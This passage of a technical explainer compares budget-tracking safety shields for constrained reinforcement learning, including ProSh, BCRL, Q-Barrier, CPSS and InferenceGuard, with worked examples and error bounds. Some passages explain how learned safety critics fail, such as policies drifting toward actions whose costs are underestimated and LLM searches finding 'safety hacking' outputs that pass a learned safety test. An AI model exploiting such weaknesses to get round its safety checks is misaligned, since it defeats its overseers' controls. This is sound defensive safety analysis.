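Start by giving each next state exactly V*_C(s′). Together with the immediate cost, this takes up c + γ_c · E( V*_C(s′) ), which is Q*_C(s, a) by the Bellman equation. An amount of y − Q*_C(s, a) is left over. The simplest way to use it is to add the same sum to every next state's budget, after dividing by γ_c for the change of units:

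x′ = V*_C(s′) + (y − Q*_C(s, a))/γ_c

In the example with two branches, y = 0.5 and Q*_C(s, a) = 0.5, so nothing is left over.

| Next state | Minimal cost-to-go | Budget after subtraction | Budget under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Good | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The robot incurs a cost of 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, so its expected cost is 0.5. In the chain of four decisions, the shield now allows B only once, as with safety levels.

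*Beyond Hard Constraints* calls this rule, with y = x, soft budget-tracking. It applies the same idea to the start of an episode, since the robot may start in a good or bad position by chance. The initial budget is V*_C(s₀) + d − E( V*_C(s₀) ). Suppose half of all episodes start in the open, with a minimal cost of 1, and half among hazards, with a minimal cost of 5. If d = 4, the robot gets a budget of 2 in the open and 6 among the hazards. Giving it 4 in both cases would repeat the earlier mistake, because episodes that start among hazards would still incur a cost of 5, those that start in the open could incur 4, and the average could reach 4.5, which is above d.

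A limit on probability applies across all the branches an episode might take, but a shield observes only one, so Heck and colleagues' shields make assumptions about the others. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst policy elsewhere and permits risk only after enough safe actions. In tests, it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest policy elsewhere and adds up the risk taken beyond that. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is limited. Soft budget-tracking needs no such assumption because it fixes every branch's budget before chance picks one, so risk taken in one branch cannot use up another's share.

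### Why the budget can rise after bad luck

In the bad state of the example, the budget rose from 0.5 to 1 because x, under this rule, is an allowance for expected future cost. When that expected cost rises for reasons outside the policy's control, the allowance rises to match.

The margin m = x − V*_C(s), the part of the budget beyond the cheapest continuation, makes this clearer. With y = x, the rule becomes

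m′ = ( m − (Q*_C(s, a) − V*_C(s)) )/γ_c.

An action reduces the policy's margin only by the difference between its expected cost and the lowest expected cost of any action. When the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost, the margin changes only through discounting, even if the actual cost turns out to be high.

In the first pass through the loop, the wide turn had an estimated cost of 0.8 and the budget was 2. If 0.5 of that estimate came from an even chance of brushing a hazard and 0.3 from careful driving afterwards, the next budget without discounting is 0.3 + 2 − 0.8 = 1.5, whether or not the robot touches the hazard. The expected total can then reach 2.5 contacts if the robot touches the hazard and 1.5 if it doesn't. The average is 2, as intended, but a single episode may well exceed the limit. By contrast, subtraction left the robot with a budget of 1 after the contact.

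The budget rule doesn't use actual costs, so it relies heavily on the critic. If the critic estimates a cost of 0 everywhere around a hazard, the robot can hit the hazard at every step without its budget changing. If the rule subtracted actual costs instead, the budget would soon drop below zero and the backup policy would take over, although a backup policy based on the same critic might do no better.

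Subtraction is the right rule if the limit applies to the cost actually incurred. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that may use a limited number of steps, tokens or calls to outside software. After each turn, the method subtracts what the agent has used and writes the remainder into the text the agent sees. A call that fails by bad luck still uses part of the budget. To keep every episode within such a limit, a shield would need to compare x with the highest cost that could still follow. In the example with two branches, this cost is 1, so the shield would block the free action.

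Some methods track actual costs without blocking actions. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study tasks that never end and add a running total of the constraint violation to the state. The larger the total, the higher the penalty on further violations, up to a fixed maximum. This gives the policy an incentive to compensate later for costs that were high by chance. Over T steps, the total violation grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average per step shrinks toward zero. Sauté RL, an earlier method for limits that must hold in every episode, makes the penalty infinite once the budget is used up.

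### A separate budget for each action

ProSh uses the same update rule. In the version presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write it as

γ_c · x′ = y − Q_C(s, a) + γ_c · V_C(s′),

where V_C(s′) is the critic's lowest estimate in the next state. Dividing by γ_c gives the formula for soft budget-tracking, with the learned critic in place of the true minimal cost-to-go. (The October 2025 version looks different because it multiplies the budgets of states, but not those of actions, by γ_c.)

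The two methods differ in how they choose y. BCRL sets y = x for every action, whereas ProSh lets the policy choose a budget for each action. Each y must be at least the estimated cost-to-go of its action, and the average of the y's, weighted by the actions' probabilities, must not exceed x. This allows the randomized policies that BCRL's test excludes. With x = 0.5, for example, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to an action that costs 1 and a budget of 0 to one that costs 0, and take each with probability 0.5. Learning is harder, however, because the policy must learn good budgets as well as good actions.

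Neither method lets the policy choose how to divide the leftover budget among the next states. The coin-toss counterexample of Heck and colleagues shows why this matters. Both places have a minimal cost of 0, so under the limit of 0.5 the rule gives each a budget of 0.5. Suppose only one of the fatal actions earns a reward. The best policy within the limit takes that action whenever it can. BCRL blocks the action because its cost of 1 exceeds 0.5, and ProSh permits it half the time, for half the reward. A budget of 1 for the place with the rewarded action and 0 for the other would have permitted the best policy.

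An equal division has a practical advantage, however, because it does not require the probability of each next state. Unequal additions would require those probabilities to keep the average within y. The earlier shield with safety levels had a model, so it could let the agent choose a level for every next state. For ProSh, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a "risk-worthiness" function to guide the division. Their proof that shielded policies can reach the best permitted reward covers only deterministic environments. *Beyond Hard Constraints* also acknowledges that soft budget-tracking may exclude some policies that meet the threshold. In its grid-world test with random slips, the method earned slightly less than the best possible policy, and the gap closed as the slips became rarer.

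To handle several kinds of cost, such as collisions and battery use, *Beyond Hard Constraints* proposes a critic and a budget for each kind, and an action must pass every test. But the proof that some action always passes no longer applies. Suppose the robot has budgets of 1 contact and 2 units of charge. A direct route makes 3 contacts and uses 1 unit, while a detour makes no contacts and uses 4 units. The direct route is within the charge budget and the detour is within the contact budget, but neither is within both.

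### The two rules on recorded data

*Beyond Hard Constraints* compares subtraction with soft budget-tracking in its appendix. In SafetyGym, a set of 21 simulated robot tasks, the soft rule did slightly better. Its average cost was 57 percent of the threshold, against 65 percent for subtraction, and its normalized reward was 0.38, against 0.36. These differences are small compared with the spread of the results. Differences were larger on some tasks. The soft rule raised the reward of a one-legged hopping robot from 0.32 to 0.66 but lowered that of HalfCheetah from 0.99 to 0.93.

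Subtraction kept the average cost below the threshold in all 21 tasks, even though it allows double spending in theory. This may be because the learned policies left much of their budgets unused.

Subtraction did better than the soft rule in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with deterministic transitions. The two rules would have been identical there if the critic had been exact. The most likely explanation is the critic's errors, which affect both the budget and the test in the soft rule but only the test in subtraction, because subtraction uses the measured cost for the budget.

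### A share for each step

A simpler way to keep a total within its limit is to divide the limit among the time steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) fixes the shares before the episode starts. If the probability of failure must stay below ε over T steps, each step may get a share of ε/T. An action passes if, assuming the backup policy takes over right after it, the probability of eventual failure is below that step's share. For episodes without a fixed end, the shares can shrink over time so that their sum stays finite.

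This requires no running budget, but unused shares are lost. In the chain of four decisions, each step would get a share of 0.025, so action B, with its risk of 0.1, would never pass, even though taking it once is within the limit. The test also counts risk that no action can avoid. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the share is 0.0001, so the task policy could never act in an environment where even the backup policy has a 1 percent chance of eventual failure. Soft budget-tracking would deduct only the risk that the task policy adds.

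CPSS, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, recalculates the shares as it goes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps:

threshold = (budget − cost so far)/(steps left)

The shield then multiplies this threshold by a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the immediate cost of the proposed action exceeds the scaled threshold, the shield replaces that action with a fallback.

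With a budget of 10 and 1,000 steps, CPSS starts by allowing a cost of 0.01 per step. If each contact has a cost of 1, CPSS blocks every contact until about the last ten steps, even if the traffic factor is 1 and the robot has used none of the budget. It then allows one contact per step. It therefore blocks early contacts even when they would save the robot a long detour.

The more serious limitation is that CPSS tests only the immediate cost. It would allow the shortcut that ends in a tight bend because the shortcut itself has no hazards, even though the robot might reach the bend too fast to avoid a contact. Tomashevskiy's analysis assumes that every state the robot encounters offers an action whose cost is within the threshold. Under this assumption, the total cost stays within the budget in every episode, since no step's cost can exceed the remaining budget. But the assumption excludes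 the situations that a cost-to-go critic is meant to detect, such as the bad state in the two-branch example.

The assumption is less demanding if costs rise gradually before an accident. In Tomashevskiy's driving simulations, the cost depends on the distance to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, so it can serve as an early warning. The tests covered merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack, each under four levels of change in the traffic. The baseline was an unshielded policy trained with DQN, a standard method for learning Q-functions. Adding CPSS to it reduced the average collision rate by about 92 percent, from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

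| Task | Collision rate without a shield | Collision rate with CPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |

The improvement was uneven. In merging under the strongest changes in traffic, the collision rate was 0.0254 without the shield and 0.0198 with it. There were few training runs, and in several settings the standard deviation of the baseline's collision rate was larger than the rate. The main gap is that Tomashevskiy compares CPSS only with a policy that has no shield. A shield that blocked every action below a fixed distance might have prevented most of the same collisions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the running budget contributed.

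## How the shield overrides the policy

In front of the gap, the cost critic estimated 3.1 contacts, over the budget of 2, so the shield replaced the robot's choice with the wide turn. The shield could instead have let the robot drive through the gap some of the time, or made it drive through more gently. The override rule determines how much reward the robot gives up and what happens when the critic is wrong.

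### Blocking every action over the budget

Hard filtering permits an action only if

Q_C(s, a) ≤ x

and takes the backup action if nothing passes. When the policy spreads its probability over several actions, there are two ways to treat the ones that fail. Suppose the policy chooses the gap with probability 0.5, a slow lane with an estimated cost of 1.5 with probability 0.3, and the wide turn with probability 0.2. A shield that replaces each failed proposal with the backup action leaves the slow lane at 0.3 and raises the wide turn to 0.7. A shield that removes the gap and rescales the rest gets 0.6 for the slow lane and 0.4 for the wide turn, which keeps the policy's own preference between them. The hard version of Q-Barrier rescales, and takes the cheapest action only if every action fails.

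In a two-action problem from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, hard filtering reduces the reward a policy can earn. The risky action has a reward and a cost of 1, while the safe action has a reward and a cost of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the risky action, so the policy earns 0 instead of the 0.5 it could earn on average by choosing each action half the time. A better critic would not help, because the estimates are already exact. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not help either, because the filter would still block the risky action, although the best permitted policy would then earn 0.99 on average. Sauté RL also misses the optimum, because an episode with the risky action has a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget.

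The loss is largest when a single action uses much of the budget. If each contact costs 1 and outcomes are deterministic, a robot with a budget of 5.5 can still make five contacts in a row, leaving only 0.5 unused.

The sharp boundary also makes the shield sensitive to small errors in the critic's estimates. With a budget of 2, the shield always allows an action estimated at 1.99 and always blocks one estimated at 2.01. If the critic is typically off by 0.5, whether an action near the boundary passes is largely a matter of chance. The decision can also change from one step to the next, so a robot may head for the gap, turn away and head for it again.

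### Mixing in the backup action

ProSh changes the probabilities before the robot draws an action. The policy outputs a probability P_a and a budget y_a for each action a. The shield first raises any y_a below the critic's estimate Q_C(s, a) to that estimate. It then computes the average budget, t = Σ P_a y_a, and compares it with the running budget x. As before, V_C(s) is the critic's lowest estimate for any action in state s.

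- If t ≤ x, the proposal fits and the shield changes nothing.
- If V_C(s) ≤ x < t, the shield takes the backup action with probability λ and follows the proposal otherwise.
- If x < V_C(s), not even the cheapest action fits. The shield takes the backup action and gives it the whole remaining budget.

The weight in the middle case is

λ = (t − x)/(t − V_C(s)).

This is the smallest weight on the backup action that brings the average budget down to x. The backup action has a budget of V_C(s), so the new average is (1 − λ)t + λV_C(s), and setting this equal to x gives the formula. In the two-action problem, suppose the policy always proposes the risky action with a budget of 1. Then λ = (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0) = 0.5, and the shield replaces the proposal with the optimal coin toss. In front of the gap, λ = (3.1 − 2)/(3.1 − 0.8), or about 0.48, so the robot drives through the gap 52 percent of the time.

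With mixing, small errors near the boundary have small effects. If the cost estimate for an action rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the probability of the backup action rises from 0 to about 0.8 percent, whereas a hard filter would switch from always permitting the action to never permitting it. Large errors are still dangerous. If the critic estimates 1.5 for the gap instead of 3.1, the proposal fits the budget and the robot always drives through.

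The budgets the policy proposes also affect how often the robot drives through. If the policy assigns 5 to the gap, to have some budget left for later, λ rises to 0.71 and the robot drives through only 29 percent of the time. Giving an action a larger budget makes it rarer but leaves the policy more freedom afterwards.

The backup action leaves no such freedom, because its budget in the mixture is exactly V_C(s). Under ProSh's update rule, the next budget then equals the lowest estimate in the next state, so any proposal above that estimate gives λ = 1. If the critic stays fixed and there is no exploration noise, a single draw of the backup action restricts the robot to the lowest-cost actions for the rest of the episode. Even a small excess can lead to this. Suppose careful driving has zero cost and the policy's proposals exceed the running budget by 1 percent at every step. The chance of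 drawing the backup action is then only about 1 percent per step, but the chance of drawing it at least once in 100 steps is about 63 percent. To avoid this, the policy must learn to keep its proposals within the budget.

Mixing is also a blunt correction, because it reduces the probability of every proposed action by the same factor. If the policy chooses the gap and the slow lane half the time each, then t = 2.3 and λ = 0.2, so the shielded robot takes each of them 40 percent of the time and the wide turn 20 percent. It takes the slow lane less often than the policy proposed, even though the slow lane alone would fit the budget. Taking the gap 31 percent of the time and the slow lane otherwise would use the same budget without any wide turns.

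Because mixing controls only an average, half the episodes in the two-action problem still cost 1, twice the threshold.

### Making expensive actions less likely

Q-Barrier neither forbids an action nor calculates the exact mixture that fits the budget. It gives each action the weight

w(a) = π(a) · exp( −max(0, Q_C(s, a) − x) )

and divides by the sum of the weights to get probabilities. Actions within the budget keep their original weight. Beyond the budget, each additional unit of predicted overspending divides the weight by about 2.7. Suppose the budget is 2 and three equally likely actions have predicted costs of 1, 2.5 and 5. Their weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.61 : 0.05, so their probabilities are about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The shield therefore takes an over-budget action about 40 percent of the time.

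Kwon and colleagues chose this rule because the estimates come from learned models. They treat a predicted overspend as a warning sign, not as proof that an action is unsafe. A small error in an estimate then changes the action probabilities only slightly, whereas it could make a hard filter reverse its decision. The rule also leaves every candidate action with a nonzero probability.

The drawback is that the rule doesn't guarantee that the average cost stays within the budget. In the example, the average predicted cost happens to be 1.67, within the budget of 2. If the lowest-cost action had a predicted cost of 2 instead of 1, the probabilities would stay the same and the average would be about 2.27.

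The rule also depends on the unit of cost. If the designer measured cost in tenths of a contact, the overspend of 0.5 would become 5, and the shield would take an over-budget action less than 1 percent of the time. A hard filter and ProSh's mixture would not change.

A more serious weakness is that lowering the budget has no effect once the cost of every action meets or exceeds it. If the three actions cost 4, 4.5 and 7, their probabilities are again 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03 with a budget of 4, and they are the same with a budget of 0. Lowering the budget adds the same amount to every overspend, which scales every weight by the same factor, and that factor cancels when the shield divides by the sum. A hard filter would take the lowest-cost action here, while soft reweighting still takes a higher-cost one 40 percent of the time.

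### How the hard and soft rules compare

Kwon and colleagues ran Q-Barrier with each rule and left everything else unchanged. The results were similar in most tasks. In SafeDarkRoom, the grid world with hidden hazards, the hard filter had slightly lower cost and return. In HalfCheetah, it had higher cost and return. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the large prediction errors in that task, which can move actions across the boundary in either direction.

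The HalfCheetah result is surprising because, for the same candidate actions and budget, the hard filter's average predicted cost cannot be higher than the soft rule's. Its higher actual cost must therefore come from prediction errors or from the states the robot reached after its earlier choices. The result is evidence that the critic was unreliable in this task, but only weak evidence that soft reweighting is safer in general.

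The rules may have performed similarly because they rarely disagreed. Kwon and colleagues counted how often the soft shield executed an over-budget action while the budget was not yet overspent. They separately counted how often none of eight candidate actions passed.

| Task | Over-budget action executed | No candidate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ant | 2.7% | 2.6% |
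| HalfCheetah | 22.5% | 20.7% |

If the two counts describe similar situations, the soft shield seldom took an over-budget action when a permitted one was available. In most of the remaining cases, a hard filter would also have had to exceed the budget. Both counts use Q-Barrier's enlarged budget, so the share of actions over the real budget may be higher.

Multiplying the overspend by a factor β before taking the exponential makes the soft rule stricter. As β grows, the rule approaches a hard filter, which chooses the lowest-cost action when no action passes. Kwon and colleagues varied β in SafeDarkRoom with a simpler version of their model, trained without the additional prediction tasks. Raising β from 0.1 to 10 reduced the average cost from 1.82 to 0.95, but the return fell from 0.78 to 0.22. With the full model, switching to a hard filter had reduced the return only slightly. A stricter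 rule may therefore lower the return substantially mainly when the critic is poor. However, the simpler model was trained with β = 1 and used the stricter rule only in testing, which may also have contributed to the drop.

The same experiment included a rule that penalizes an action's whole predicted cost, regardless of the budget. At β = 1, the budget-based rule had a return of 0.77 and a cost of 1.75, compared with 0.63 and 1.83 for the plain penalty. The plain penalty discourages risk even when the budget allows it, which explains the lower return. But neither rule was better at every setting. At β = 5, the budget-based rule had a lower cost (1.06 against 1.38) but also a lower return (0.38 against 0.43).

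### Choosing among continuous actions

When motor commands are continuous, Q-Barrier draws a few candidate actions from the policy, eight by default, and applies its rule to them. It leaves out the factor π(a) because likely actions already appear more often among the candidates, so including it would count their probability twice.

The hard version's backup action is only the lowest-cost of eight candidates from the policy. If a tenth of the policy's proposals would pass the test, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 57 percent with eight candidates and 97 percent with 32. But if the policy proposes only fast maneuvers, even the lowest-cost of a thousand candidates will be fast. When Kwon and colleagues varied the number of candidates between 4 and 32, results on the two navigation tasks hardly changed. In the running tasks, more candidates tended to raise both return and cost,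 most clearly with the hard version.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) describes *feasible-future decoding*, which also works with a finite set of candidates. The method is for robots whose policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It keeps the network fixed and includes the remaining budget in the state it uses to evaluate possible futures.

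ProSh uses its backup actor instead of searching among the policy's proposals. The backup actor can output a careful action that the main policy would never propose, but the shield then depends on how well the backup actor has learned. The main policy outputs two actions, a budget for each, and the probability of choosing one over the other, as in the example with the gap and the slow lane. Two actions are enough in principle for a deterministic environment with one cost limit. The shield adds the backup action as a third option and limits λ to between 0 and 1. This limit also covers proposals that already fit the budget.

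For this step, the October 2025 version of *ProSh* prints the smaller of the proposed budget and the critic's estimate, although its definition requires the larger. With the smaller value, the policy could assign a budget of 0 to the gap and pass the test every time.

### Weakening an action instead of replacing it

When actions are continuous, the shield can also override the policy by scaling down the proposed action. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie et al., 2025) trains a second network, the regulator, to do this. The regulator receives the state, the proposed action and the higher of two critics' cost estimates. It outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each component of the action, such as the torque at each joint, and the robot executes the action multiplied by these factors.

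Predicted cost alone would be a poor training objective, because the regulator could often minimize it by stopping the robot. Dawood and colleagues therefore add a term that grows without limit as a factor approaches zero. For an action with one component and a factor ρ, the regulator minimizes

u · Q_C(s, ρa) − v · log ρ,

where u and v are positive weights. Suppose the predicted cost is proportional to the size of the action, and u = v. An action with a predicted cost of 4 then gets a factor of 0.25, which reduces its cost to 1, and an action with a cost of 0.5 remains unchanged. In this simple case, the ratio v/u acts as a fixed allowance for each action's predicted cost. The regulator has no running budget, so the allowance stays the same however much the robot has already spent. Dawood and colleagues aim for as few violations as possible and set the permitted cost to zero.

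They prefer scaling because it leaves the policy's exploration largely intact and requires no model of the robot. Scaling works well when smaller actions are safer, as with limits on speed, torque or contact force. In simulated locomotion tasks with such limits, they report up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods. That figure is the most favorable of many comparisons, and each result averages three training runs.

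Scaling fails when safety requires a strong action. A robot rolling toward a wall may need to brake hard, but the regulator can only weaken what the policy proposes. If the policy proposes to accelerate, the regulator can at most reduce the acceleration to zero, and the robot keeps rolling. Scaling each part of an action by a separate factor can also change the action's direction. A robot with two driven wheels turns right when the left wheel runs at 1 and the right wheel at 0.8. If the regulator halves only the left value, the robot turns left.

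### A budget for generated text

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action and the prompt with the text so far as the state. A separate cost model rates how harmful the response is. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a budget of 10 and subtracts costs as they occur. Subtraction is appropriate here because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the limit applies to every response, not to the average.

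Tracking the budget is not enough by itself. When Ji and colleagues added it to two methods that choose one token at a time, it had no influence until it ran out, and by then the response could not recover. InferenceGuard therefore looks further ahead:

1. It samples 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each from the language model.
2. A critic reads the model's internal activations and the remaining budget. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the finished response will be.
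3. Continuations with more than a 50 percent predicted chance of staying within the budget keep their helpfulness score. The others get a large penalty.
4. If none passes, InferenceGuard samples once more and excludes the tokens that failed continuations had at the same positions.
5. It keeps the best quarter and extends them in the same way.

This is a hard filter on blocks of text. If the second attempt also fails, InferenceGuard proceeds with continuations that did not pass. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the language model's size, and learns from five complete responses to each training prompt. Since the unguided language model wrote those responses, the critic predicts how that model would continue rather than the safest possible continuation. It can therefore reject an opening that a more careful continuation would have made harmless, like the shortcut with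 the tight bend.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, which has no safety training, and Beaver, which has been trained for safety. The table shows the share of responses within the budget and the average helpfulness score. All the search methods used 128 candidates.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: helpfulness | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: helpfulness |
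|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Search with a fixed charge for cost | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Search with a budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

For Alpaca, the critic added only about 3 percentage points. The larger improvement, from 58.9 to 88.1 percent, seems to come from the second attempt, since the version without the critic is otherwise similar to the simpler budget search. Alpaca's responses were less helpful than with the budget search, and each took 71 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone.

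The comparison with a cost penalty is less informative than it looks, because Ji and colleagues fixed the penalty at 5 per unit of cost rather than adjusting it until the limit was met. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a small set of examples to estimate the penalty for a limit on average cost.

The phrase "almost surely safe" refers to a theorem about an ideal policy. As in Sauté RL, the task cost becomes infinite once the budget runs out. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget then has infinite expected cost, so an optimal policy with finite expected cost never exceeds it. InferenceGuard approximates such a policy with a limited number of samples and a learned critic, and about 9 percent of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget. The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, but many of the average costs in the results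 are negative.

The same cost model guides the search and grades the finished responses, so the 100 percent for Beaver means that none was a violation according to this model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for when an unsafe response passes a learned safety test. A search through many candidates can find such responses, just as a policy finds actions whose costs a critic underestimates. More candidates are therefore not always better. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that when the reward and cost models have errors, even an unlimited number of candidates may not lead to the best response. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

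## What the shield guarantees

A budget shield checks one action at a time, but the designer's limit applies to the expected cost of a whole episode. A short proof connects the two and shows where an inaccurate critic allows extra cost, and how much.

### With a perfect critic

Suppose first that Q_C equals Q*_C. The shield gives the chosen action a budget y of at least Q*_C(s, a) and sets the next budget to x′ = V*_C(s′) + (y − Q*_C(s, a))/γ_c. Adding the immediate cost to the discounted average of the next budget gives

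c + γ_c · E( x′ ) = c + γ_c · E( V*_C(s′) ) − Q*_C(s, a) + y = y,

because the first two terms in the middle add up to Q*_C(s, a), by the Bellman equation. So y pays for exactly this step's cost and the average budget for the next step. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, y is at most x. If c₀, c₁, c₂ are the costs of the first three steps and x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ the budgets before and after them, then

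E( c₀ ) ≤ x₀ − γ_c · E( x₁ )

γ_c · E( c₁ ) ≤ γ_c · E( x₁ ) − γ_c² · E( x₂ )

γ_c² · E( c₂ ) ≤ γ_c² · E( x₂ ) − γ_c³ · E( x₃ )

and so on. When we add these lines, every budget cancels except the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The last budget cannot be negative, because it is at least V*_C of the state the robot has reached. The expected discounted cost is therefore at most x₀, however long the episode lasts.

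For example, suppose the robot starts with a budget of 2, without discounting, and always assigns its whole budget. If the first step costs 0.5 on average, the average budget after it is 1.5. If the second costs 0.4 on average, the average budget falls to 1.1. In a single episode the budget may rise or fall by chance, but the expected cost so far and the average remaining budget always add up to 2.

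*Beyond Hard Constraints* proves by induction on the number of steps that in BCRL, where y = x, the expected cost of the rest of the episode never exceeds the current budget. This holds for every combination of state and budget that the shield can reach. When the starting position is random, the initial budgets average d, so the expected cost of an episode is at most d, the designer's limit. The only condition is that d must be at least the average cost of the most careful driving possible.

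The proof does not use the reward, so the guarantee holds for any policy whose actions all pass the test, even one trained to cause as much damage as possible.

BCRL meets the theorem's conditions only approximately. It trains the policy on recorded actions, each paired with a budget large enough to cover it, and relies on the policy staying close to these examples. *Beyond Hard Constraints* reports that no extra penalty was necessary in practice. But if the trained policy outputs an action that fails the test, the theorem no longer applies, even if the critic is perfect.

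### A leak at every step

A real shield uses the learned Q_C and V_C, both in its test and in its budget update. The same addition then leaves a remainder:

c + γ_c · E( x′ ) = y + ρ(s, a), where ρ(s, a) = c + γ_c · E( V_C(s′) ) − Q_C(s, a).

This ρ is the signed Bellman residual. It is positive when the critic's estimate for an action is lower than the immediate cost plus the critic's estimate of what follows. Suppose the critic estimates 1.5 for the gap between the hazards, but driving through it always causes one contact and leads to a place where the critic's lowest estimate is 2.1. Without discounting, the residual is 1 + 2.1 − 1.5 = 1.6. If the robot assigns the gap its budget of 2, it incurs a cost of 1 and gets a new budget of 2.1 + (2 − 1.5) = 2.6. The incurred cost and the new budget add up to 3.6, which exceeds the original budget by the residual of 1.6.

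Such leaks add up over the episode:

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + E( Σ_t γ_c^t · ρ(s_t, a_t) ).

If no estimate of the critic is off by more than Δ, the estimate for the action can be too low by Δ and the estimate for the next state too high by Δ. Each leak is then at most Δ + γ_cΔ, which is less than 2Δ. Adding up 2Δ per step with discounting gives the bound that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state for ProSh in the AAMAS version:

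expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c), provided that x₀ ≥ V_C(s₀).

If the initial budget is below V_C(s₀), the shield can only allow the actions with the lowest estimated cost. The proof in the October 2025 version of the paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues then gives a cost limit of V_C(s₀) + 3Δ/(1 − γ_c).

That version gives the main bound in several forms. Some replace x₀ with x₀/γ_c, or 2Δ with 2γ_cΔ, which changes the term by about half a percent at the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments. Others omit the 2, which halves the amount by which the bound exceeds x₀.

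The table lists the slack 2Δ/(1 − γ_c) for several critic errors. The last row contains the largest total cost possible if no step costs more than 1.

| Critic error Δ | γ_c = 0.99 | γ_c = 0.995 | γ_c = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Largest possible cost | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

At γ_c = 0.995, an error of 0.01 in the critic's estimate adds a slack of 4 to the cost limit, which was 5 or 10 in ProSh's experiments. With an error of 0.5, the bound is useless because the slack equals the largest possible cost. To keep the slack below 1, the critic's error must be below 0.0025 on a quantity that can range from 0 to 200. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the limit more like a plain count of contacts, but it increases the effect of every error.

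These figures are not just an artifact of worst-case algebra, because a simple example comes very close to the bound. Suppose that at every step the robot can choose a careful lane, where it never touches anything, or a fast lane with a 2 percent chance of a contact. The minimal costs-to-go are 0 and 0.02. A critic that estimates 0.01 for both is never off by more than 0.01, yet the shield then lets a robot with a budget of only 0.01 take the fast lane at every step. At γ_c = 0.995, the robot's expected discounted cost is 0.02 × 200 = 4, and the bound is 4.01. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their bound tight, and in this sense it is. The forms of the bound without the factor of 2 would allow a cost of only about 2, so they cannot be right.

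### Which errors are expensive

Only positive residuals add to the cost. When the critic overestimates the cost of the chosen action relative to what follows, the residual is negative and offsets positive residuals elsewhere in the sum.

Even underestimates can be nearly harmless if they are the same everywhere. Suppose every estimate is too low by k. The estimates for the action and the next state are then both k too low, so most of the error cancels, leaving a residual of k − γ_ck, or (1 − γ_c)k. Over a whole episode, these residuals add up to k. With k = 0.5, the robot exceeds its budget by at most 0.5 on average, although the general bound for Δ = 0.5 allows an excess of 200. Inconsistency between estimates is what makes errors harmful. In the two-lane example, the critic overestimated the cost of the careful lane and underestimated the cost of the fast one.

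The general bound also counts errors that may never matter, since Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the robot never encounters. The sum of residuals includes only the actions the robot takes. But a designer can't just use the average residual from old data, because further training shifts the policy toward actions with underestimated costs. Once training is over and the policy is fixed, measuring the cost itself is easier.

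A designer who knew Δ could compensate for it by lowering the initial budget. With Δ = 0.01 and a limit of 5, an initial budget of 1 would guarantee the limit. ProSh's algorithm has a configurable margin for this, which it subtracts from d at the start of each episode. But computing Δ requires the true Q*_C, and a designer who had that wouldn't need a learned critic.

### Safety during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues present ProSh as safe both during and after training. Their bound holds at every stage, but early in training it is too weak to be useful. A new neural network typically outputs values near 0, while an action that is certain to cause a contact has a cost-to-go of at least 1, so the initial Δ is about 1 or more. At γ_c = 0.995, the slack is then at least about 400, which is twice the largest possible cost.

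Starting with a pessimistic critic does not help. If every estimate is 200, each residual is c + 0.995 × 200 − 200 = c − 1, which is never positive, so nothing leaks. But an initial budget below 200 no longer covers V_C(s₀), so the shield always takes the backup action, and the choice of that action is arbitrary because all the estimates are equal.

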